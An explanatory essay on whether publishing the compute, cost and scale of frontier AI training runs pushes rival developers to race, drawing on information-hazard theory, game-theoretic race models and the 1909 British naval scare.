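# Whether disclosing the scale of frontier AI training spurs rivals to match it

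## What a training figure tells a rival

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a document about it, such as a system card or technical report, and decides how much to reveal about how it made the model. Some details concern method, such as the model's design, the data and the techniques that kept training stable. Others concern scale, meaning how much computing the company used, on how many chips and at what cost.

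Governments and outside researchers ask for figures on training scale because they help in judging how fast the field is moving and which models need a closer look. But by 2024, frontier labs were increasingly withholding how much computation they used to train their flagship models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). More open companies have also begun to disclose less. AI21 Labs, a high scorer in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on how much they publish, gave a total for its training computation in 2024 but declined to a year later.

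When companies withhold the size of a training run, the usual reason is trade secrecy. Some safety researchers worry instead that a competitor who learns how large the leader's run was may buy more chips or shorten its safety tests to keep up. Publication could then speed up a race these researchers want to slow. But if they are wrong, companies can use their worry as a respectable excuse to hide numbers that the public has good reason to see.

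### The figures a developer can publish

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's chips work through trillions of short pieces of text, called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

The parameter count is how many of those adjustable numbers the model has; OpenAI reported 175 billion for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

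A cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together to work on one training run. Developers give its size either as a number of chips or as electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts. Cost can mean the price of the computing time for a single run, or capital expenditure, which is a company's spending on long-lived assets, such as data centers and chips, that serve many runs. Training loss is the model's average prediction error on the training text, so lower is better. Some developers publish it as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

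A model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. As error has fallen, models have also become better at practical tasks such as professional exams, though in jumps that are harder to forecast. A compute total interests competitors, even without other details, because they know these patterns as well as the publisher does and can estimate the model's error from scaling curves they already have.

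### Teaching a rival and provoking one

A recipe hazard is the risk that a rival learns from a disclosed detail how to build the same system. A race-signaling hazard is the risk that rivals learn from a disclosed figure where the frontier stands, and so invest more or cut back on safety. Only the second can affect a rival who already knows how to build the system.

If a company announces that its next training run will use ten times the compute of its last, the rivals best placed to act on the news are those that have already mastered every technique. By contrast, if it publishes a new way of keeping training stable on very large clusters, the risk is that it teaches the method to rivals that don't already use it.

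Companies tend to justify their silence by saying that disclosure would reveal how they build their models. In responding to the Transparency Index, Google said that "specific numbers of FLOPs, along with parameters, could give competitors an idea" of its approach when combined with the other details the Index asks for. For dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these figures can estimate the third. A run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) on a dense model with one trillion parameters implies about 17 trillion tokens, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is a design choice worth copying. A rival that knows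 only the compute total cannot use the formula to find either of the other two.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) states the race-signaling hazard most plainly. It considers what companies should reveal about the models their own staff use for AI research, including how they divide computing power among uses such as serving customers, capabilities research and safety work. According to the paper, if a company publicly reported a large shift of compute toward internal use, its competitors might feel they had to accelerate their own automated research, even though the report revealed no techniques. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only normalized or high-level summaries and, where even those might feed a race, reporting privately to regulators or to outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

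Earlier papers gave similar warnings. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that competing developers who share test results might behave less responsibly, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned that leaks of information held by policymakers could make racing worse. As stated, both concerns are inferred from incentives rather than from observed reactions. Incentives alone also don't determine whether disclosure would spur a rival or slow it down. A developer who feared that the leader was ten times ahead could relax on learning that the gap is small, and one who discovered that it was hopelessly behind could give up. Game theorists have therefore built models of such races, as in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

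### Where this sits in Bostrom's typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard treatment of harmful truths, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards by how the information spreads and what kind of harm it does.

The recipe hazard is close to what Bostrom called a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. For the company that loses its secret, it is also what he called an intellectual property hazard.

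The race-signaling hazard has no single counterpart in Bostrom's typology. Much of it is an attention hazard, the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even a known one. Everyone in the field knows that scale works, but a published number for a successful run may make this more vivid to a board that has to approve a budget. It is also partly a competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor obtains information, becomes stronger and so weakens the publisher's position. But the harm extends beyond the publisher, because if two developers both hurry their safety tests, the people put at risk include many who compete with nobody. Bostrom's norm hazard fits better, since it covers cases where the best conduct for each party depends on what it expects of the others. A developer who would test carefully among careful rivals might stop doing so once a published figure led it to believe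 that the others were rushing.

Bostrom also describes a "signaling hazard", which concerns what people's words and acts reveal about their own hidden qualities. His example is serious academics who avoid an important topic because it attracts crackpots and working on it would make them look flaky. The harm there comes through reputation, whereas in "race-signaling" the signal is news about position and the harm comes from the spending and haste of whoever receives it.

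He observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and look into it harder, which complicates the case for secrecy. Similarly, if a company that has always published its compute totals suddenly stops, its rivals can speculate about why.

### What 10^26 FLOP amounts to

Suppose a company announces that it used 10^26 FLOP to train a model. This is large but no record. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives the largest known run as that of Grok 4, at about five times as much. A rival can turn the announced number into a budget with a formula that the European Commission gives in the same guidelines:

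C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the fraction of that peak which the chips achieve on average. Take Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for it, so 10^15 is close enough. Chips in a big cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so put U at 40%. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and the run takes

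10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 694 hours, or 29 days. Renting it at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million.

That is the price of matching the run, but the rival still doesn't know how many parameters the model has, which text the developer chose, or how the developer turned the raw model into a useful product. A company could spend the $140 million and get a poor model if it lacks the skills to work these out itself, but a company that has them can now put a number in a budget request. By the test above, publishing only a compute total is close to a pure case of race signaling.

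The price is softer than it looks, because chip rents move. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The 69 million chip-hours stay the same throughout:

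| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | $118 million |
| $2.00 (the assumption above) | $139 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $163 million |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $190 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | $245 million |

Rent may also be the wrong measure of what a rival would have to pay, because hardly anyone can rent 100,000 chips for one month. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and that AI labs were taking large clusters on contracts of four or five years. A rival who wants to repeat the run needs the cluster, which costs far more than a month's rent. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion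 in capital costs. At those ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion and need about 160 megawatts. A disclosed chip count or power figure could therefore put more pressure on a competitor than a FLOP total does, even though the FLOP total looks more exact.

A compute figure is more useful to a rival before a training run than long after it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could share a run's expected compute and its expected start and end dates before it begins, either publicly or only with trusted partners. A rival who saw these figures could estimate the size of the cluster. For example, a 60-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% use implies about 48,000 H100s, and the rival would know this before the model existed. The figure becomes less useful as algorithms improve. According to *The Role of Compute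 Thresholds for AI Governance*, researchers estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, so a competitor who starts nine months later with up-to-date methods needs roughly half as much.

### Why two totals rarely measure the same thing

Developers measure training compute differently, so the calculation is wrong to assume that 10^26 FLOP means the same thing whoever publishes it. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, found that the industry has no consistent way to measure compute, and that in some cases even the divisions of one large company measure it differently. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. European law requires a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and the generation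 of synthetic data (training text that another model writes).

Existing rules for counting operations partly agree. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, recommends counting every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, and the Commission does the same. This is simple, but it makes FLOP a less reliable guide to chip-hours, because chips perform low-precision operations faster. Both also exclude operations that a developer repeats only to save memory.

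The Forum and the Commission calculate training compute from hardware differently. For rough first assessments, the Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, while the Commission also multiplies by actual utilization. In the worked example, the Forum's shortcut would give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 10^26. The Commission accepts any estimate within a 30% margin of error, so the example's estimated cost could range from about $97 million to $181 million at the same $2 rent. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing for all 100.

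A larger difficulty is that the total leaves out much of what now makes a model good. The Commission doesn't count the compute that went into a "teacher" model when a developer trains a smaller "student" to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training budget. A developer with a strong unreleased model could therefore publish a small but accurate figure for its student.

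Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, also distorts the comparison. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, compared with 48% for its GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 built on GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. A rival could therefore match GPT-4o's total compute and still fall well short of o1.

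Rivals react to what they believe, so a leader that counts its training compute generously can alarm them with a run no bigger than their own, and one that counts narrowly can leave them complacent. Bostrom's typology of information hazards covers only true information, but a compute total can be true under its publisher's counting rule and still mislead anyone who uses a different one.

### Four questions for any case

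Companies and governments seldom explain their motives in full, so it is hard to tell whether a disclosed figure spurred a rival to act. Four questions help distinguish a reaction from a coincidence, whether the rivals are building battleships or data centers.

1. Did the rival's plans change after the figure appeared? The date that counts is that of the decision, which may come well before the announcement. Large chip contracts take months to arrange, so a company that unveils a new cluster a week after a competitor's disclosure had almost certainly begun planning it earlier.

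2. Did the rival cite the figure? A budget paper or an internal memo that names the number is good evidence that somebody used it. It is weaker evidence that the number changed anything, because people who already want more money will reach for whatever figure supports the request. Silence proves little, since most such papers stay private.

3. Did the rival match that very quantity? Someone reacting to a published chip count should buy chips in similar or larger numbers. If the rival instead hurried out a similar product or cut its prices, it was more likely reacting to the competitor's product than to the scale of the training run.

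4. Could the rival have learned the same from the product, from suppliers or from satellite images? Epoch AI tracks AI data centers through satellite imagery and building permits. In September 2026, with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. A competitor with its own analysts and the same suppliers can probably do better. Where the answer is yes, an official figure adds precision and perhaps attention, and the case for withholding it has to rest on those.

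## Game models of races in which rivals see each other's position

Publishing the scale of a training run can give rivals a more exact idea of where a competitor stands. To study how such knowledge affects a race, game theorists compare model races that differ only in what the competitors know about each other. Their results conflict. Knowing everyone's position tends to make competitors more reckless in the oldest model below, but allows them to slow down together in the newest.

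### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

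A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three levels of information. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argued that this last case was close to the real situation at the time, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

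The public case with two teams is short enough to work out by hand. Call the capability gap Δ and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

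The leader gains nothing from being less careful than it has to be, so it picks the highest value that meets this condition, up to the maximum of 1:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ / e)

The paper gives the leader's safety as Δ/e, capped at 1. In a close race, the laggard's safety is exactly Δ lower, at (1 − e) times the leader's, which stops the leader from raising its own safety further.

Disaster is more likely when a rival is close behind the leader. If enmity (e) is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 takes only 0.2 of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 80%. A gap of 0.9 lowers the risk to 10%. If enmity is 0.5, the same gaps give risks of 60% and zero.

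To compare the three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that differences in capability are usually bigger than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

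| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest in every row. Teams that know everyone's capability (public information) are safer than teams that know just their own (private information) only when both enmity and μ are low. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. With public information, the danger comes from two teams being close in capability, which can happen at any level.

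In a more crowded race, with five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of 60% with no information and 67% in each of the other cases. The risk is already so high at those settings that disclosure adds little to it.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however thin the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Their article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* is the published version of the draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and it treats the competitors as two states racing for a military technology. If one state's score is ahead by L, its chance of winning is

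1 / (1 + exp(−m × L))

Here m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever either does. A state with a lead of 0.2, which it could get by giving up a fifth of full precautions, wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, and the leader's safety is again min(1, Δ/e).

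Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees that skimping on safety won't help it. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Decisiveness, m, determines which effect is larger. When m is high, either of two well-matched states can make victory likely by skimping a little more, so both do. When m is lower, the same skimping raises a state's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, so both are careful.

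With secrecy, the danger instead comes from a state that knows its own capability is poor, suspects that it is behind, and cuts corners to make up for it. Such a state is more likely to win when decisiveness is lower.

In the paper's main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information until m reaches about 6, and less dangerous above that. But secrecy isn't guaranteed to be safer even at high m. With the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe the extreme of unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49% in both cases.

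Disclosure therefore leads rivals to cut corners only when the race is both close and decisive. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be low when a technology is new and to rise once researchers can predict what more effort will achieve. Its example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 the project was taking 0.4% of American GDP. On this account, the same disclosure could calm a race in its early years and intensify it later.

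Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a historical case for each combination of gap size and knowledge. Their example of a close race with public information is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which led President Eisenhower to prioritize an American satellite program he had been content to leave behind schedule. Their example of a wide gap that everybody knows about is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states see no point in racing. For gaps that rivals don't know about, they use South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program as the narrow case and the missile gap as the wide one.

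The four cases were chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they illustrate the theory but can't test it. Sputnik was also a working product, which would have alarmed Washington even if the Soviet Union had never published a statistic. The model predicts that close rivals cut safety, but the paper documents only that the Americans hurried. The paper also concedes that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

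In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI labs regularly published results on capabilities and still spent heavily on safety research, which the earlier model doesn't predict. They also warn readers not to put too much weight on any single model, including their own.

### Laggards who don't know they are behind

In both of these models, competitors choose only how careful to be, so they cannot respond to bad news by buying more chips, or by giving up and buying fewer. Economists who study innovation contests do let competitors choose how hard to work. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, considers two competitors who must each pass two milestones to win a prize. Effort is costly, progress depends partly on luck, and neither can see the other's progress unless the organizer announces it.

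Suppose full effort costs $10 billion a year, the first milestone then takes four months on average and the second takes a year, and competitors discount future money at 10% a year. By the paper's formula, a competitor that has passed the first milestone will continue if the prize is worth at least $10 billion. A competitor that learns its rival has passed the first milestone before it will continue only if the prize is worth at least $17 billion. If the prize is worth $14 billion, the rival's announcement therefore makes the laggard quit.

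In their draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that laggards who lack information about their rivals' progress put in more effort than laggards who know they are behind. If that holds for AI companies, secrecy about the size of the leader's training runs could keep rivals spending when they would otherwise have dropped out.

Bimpikis and colleagues also describe an "encouragement effect" that works against discouragement. Competitors may not know whether the goal is achievable, and a rival's success suggests that it is. The leader's progress then gives everybody a reason to work harder. News of a very large training run can have both effects. If a developer announces that a run ten times larger than any before it has produced a much better model, rivals learn that they are behind, but they also learn that spending ten times as much pays off. A company that had been withholding money because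 it doubted the payoff could then decide to spend it.

Older contest models also differ on which competitors work hardest. According to Bimpikis and colleagues, in Harris and Vickers's model the leader works harder than the follower, and harder still as the gap narrows. In Hörner's model, firms invest most when they are far ahead and want to secure their lead, or far enough behind that they must stop the rival from getting away.

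The paper's advice is for a contest organizer who wants as much useful effort as possible, so it applies in reverse to someone who fears a race. A contest is more likely to produce an innovation if the organizer says nothing until somebody wins than if each milestone is announced immediately. However, announcing progress makes a successful contest finish sooner. Transparency could therefore mean that fewer races succeed, but that those that do finish faster.

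*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. Each Unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps and earned more money, but it also raised that player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

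Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a participant's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that position mattered was weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, a larger lead if anything raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

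This is some evidence that people take more risks when they see themselves falling behind, and stronger evidence that they copy each other. It doesn't show whether they would have behaved better without seeing each other's position, because the groups differed only in the maximum risk, not in what players could see.

### Slowing down when rivals can check

In a race that lasts for years, developers can slow down, see whether the others do the same, and speed up again if they don't. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this possibility. Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit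 grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

The firms can race, always going at full speed. Or they can pace, which for two firms level with each other and with safety means advancing together at speed g and running no risk. To compare the two, the paper defines an effective hazard, here called h, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then for each dollar of current profit

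pacing together is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Racing is worth more when h is below (1 − g)(α − β). In that range each firm would rather race whatever the other does, and pacing can't last. There is a second threshold at (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down in company. When both slow down, each loses its own growth but escapes the damage from the other's, so the net cost depends on α − β. A firm whose rival never slows down bears the whole of α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

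| Effective hazard h | In the example | Which can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle band, firms can get stuck racing even though both would be better off pacing. In the paper's example, with h = 0.9 and r = 3, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But if the rival is certain to race, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races.

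Visibility matters because pacing in this band depends on each firm's threat to race if it stops seeing the other hold back. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a time L, until it deploys them. A firm could pretend to pace while racing in secret, and have a lead of L × (1 − g) by the time its rival noticed. The rival could race in response but never close the gap.

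In the same example, assuming for simplicity a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, the paper's formula gives cheating a value of 0.377 if the lag is 0.25 and 0.410 if the lag is 1, compared with 0.400 for honest pacing. Pacing can be sustained only up to a lag of about 0.61, beyond which no threat of later racing is enough to deter cheating. These lags are in the model's own units of time, so they don't translate into months.

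Outside the middle band, visibility doesn't affect whether pacing can last. If the hazard is low enough, firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can pace at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and they suggest placing a third-party evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

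*Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can never start again. If rivals take too long to notice that a firm has stopped, it can be an equilibrium for both to keep racing until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps. But each firm would prefer to stop second, after seeing proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes waiting for that proof more attractive. In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms trust each other moderately, a modest improvement in transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

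Both papers assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. A company that also cared about everybody else's losses would find it easier to go slowly than the firms in these models do. The papers also treat development as free. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, going faster raises the risk of disaster but takes no extra money, whereas real developers have to pay for a larger cluster.

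### Buying restraint with knowledge

Rivals who know the size of the gap between them might also strike a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough of great value to whichever reaches it first. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes a failure that harms both states. The leader can also share some of its knowledge.

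Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets free technology that the leader has already tested, the leader is sure to arrive first, and only one of them runs experiments that could go wrong.

Whether the deal can hold depends on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard one step behind prefers to race because it might win. At three steps or more, the leader refuses the deal because it no longer fears the laggard enough to give up anything in exchange for its restraint. At two steps, both accept. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when the prize for finishing first is large and ordinary AI advances are profitable enough that even a laggard with no chance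 of winning would keep doing research. When ordinary advances are worth less, the deal only requires a large enough gap, and a laggard far enough behind may drop out without a deal.

Paying the laggard cash to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to be caught, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

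Here the leader deliberately teaches its rival some of how it builds its systems, using as an inducement the kind of knowledge that disclosure might otherwise leak. Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons. They count about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons and only nine that have done so, though they acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also played a part.

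### A compute figure is not a capability

In all of these models, rivals learn about position or progress. A published compute total is evidence about position, but compute is an input to training, and the previous section showed that much else can affect the result. In the no-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, teams know their resources but not their own capability. A company could therefore publish every compute figure it has and still be in that case.

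A noisy compute figure can raise the risk of disaster whether it understates or overstates the gap between teams, and overstating it can be worse. In the two-team race with enmity e = 1 and a true gap of 0.5, the leader takes half of full precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a figure convinces both teams that the gap is only 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and still wins, but the risk rises to 80%. If the figure convinces them that the gap is 0.9, the leader raises its safety level to 0.9. The laggard, which takes no precautions at this level of enmity, then unexpectedly overtakes it, and disaster is certain.

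The models also differ in which reactions they allow. Those of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues can show only whether competitors cut safety, not whether they invest more, because capabilities are fixed before the race starts. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that technology races are usually too short for states to raise their military budgets much. This assumption fits AI companies poorly, because they sign contracts for new clusters during the race. The models relevant to investment let competitors choose effort, research or speed, and they include cases where better information leads a rival to invest less.

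None of the models explains why a company would publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each side knows as given and leave the choice to disclose for later work. In their public case, both sides also learn each other's position at once, whereas a company that announces its own position still has to guess everyone else's.

It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Scaling laws let a developer predict roughly what a larger run will achieve. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this predictability is a sign of high decisiveness, and so a reason for secrecy among close rivals. But a new training method can let a developer with less compute overtake one with more, as reasoning training did, and such surprises lower decisiveness.

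In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that wants to enforce a slowdown needs to know whether its rival has sped up, and the rival's exact capability matters less. A single compute total published after an AI model's release gives little evidence of a speed-up. Regular figures on how much compute a developer is putting into research give better evidence, which is why some proposals for pacing AI development would have developers publish them.

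## Dreadnoughts in 1909 and the missile gap of 1957–1961

Outsiders rarely see the internal documents in which an AI company decides to buy more chips. Governments that raced to build battleships and missiles also kept such documents secret, but many of their archives are now open, so historians can compare what each side believed about its rival with what it ordered and what the rival was actually building. The British naval scare of 1909 and the American "missile gap" of 1957–1961 are especially useful cases because in each, a government knew some of its rival's figures, suspected that others were hidden, and spent heavily.

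### The German timetable and the British scare

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior to older ones that navies began to compare themselves by counting their ships of the new type. The count usually included battle cruisers, which were faster and carried similar guns.

Germany published its building plans as law. The Fleet Laws of 1900, 1906 and 1908 provided for 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers by 1920, according to an answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1910). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the minister behind the laws, explained in *England and the German Fleet* (1920) that the 1908 amendment added no ships but replaced old ones sooner, which meant more dreadnoughts in the next few years.

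At first British ministers trusted this timetable. In early 1908 they expected Germany to have at most nine dreadnoughts by the spring of 1911. Britain already had ten afloat or under construction, so the government ordered only two more.

That autumn, reports reached London that Germany was building warships ahead of the schedule set by its own law. The historian Matthew Seligmann traced these reports through the archives in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper wrote that shipyards had already received orders for two battleships that were not due to be ordered until April 1909. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin confirmed the story and added that the German parliament had not yet voted the money.

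The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was by then a senior manager at the arms maker Vickers. When a shipyard at Danzig turned Dawson away in early 1909, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that workers had begun a battleship's keel. He also reported that Krupp, Germany's main gun maker, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, roughly what all the main British arms firms used in a year.

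Admiralty officials concluded that ships begun early would be finished early, and asked for six new dreadnoughts. Two ministers who wanted to hold down spending, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. On 16 March 1909, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, presented Parliament with a compromise under which Britain would order four ships at once and take the power to order four more if Germany's progress required it (Hansard, 1909). After a public campaign for all eight, McKenna confirmed the second four in July, and Britain built all eight.

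Seligmann's figures show how far the fears were from the outcome:

| German dreadnoughts ready by spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Expected from the published law | 13 |
| Feared after the reports of early orders | 17 |
| Feared if Germany did the same again the next year | 21 |
| Actual | 10 |

The reports were largely accurate. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted promising two contracts early, which he said he did to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. The Admiralty's head of intelligence thought German yards could finish a battleship in little more than two years, but they needed 36 to 40 months. British observers had inspected the shipyards and gun factories and rightly admired them. They knew much less about the German navy's cumbersome purchasing rules and the chronically late deliveries of armour plate.

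McKenna had also said that Germany's power to build dreadnoughts was almost equal to Britain's. Churchill, who succeeded him, explained in Hansard (1912) that McKenna had meant the potential rate of construction, which was very different from the actual rate.

### What the law did and what the doubt did

The published law was alarming in itself. Two weeks after McKenna's speech, the opposition moved a vote of censure to demand all eight ships at once. Hansard's *Vote of Censure* records the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, telling the House that the completed German programme would produce a fleet with 33 dreadnoughts, the most powerful the world had yet seen. Grey said Britain would therefore have to replace its whole fleet, and that the parties disagreed only about when to do so.

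Uncertainty about how fast Germany was building strongly affected that timing. McKenna told Parliament that "we do not know, as we thought we did" the German rate. With the four firm orders, Britain would have 16 dreadnoughts in 1911 to Germany's possible 13. If Germany hurried its next four, it could have 17 by April 1912, and Britain would need 20 to keep its lead of three. McKenna therefore asked for four contingent ships to match the four that Germany might hurry.

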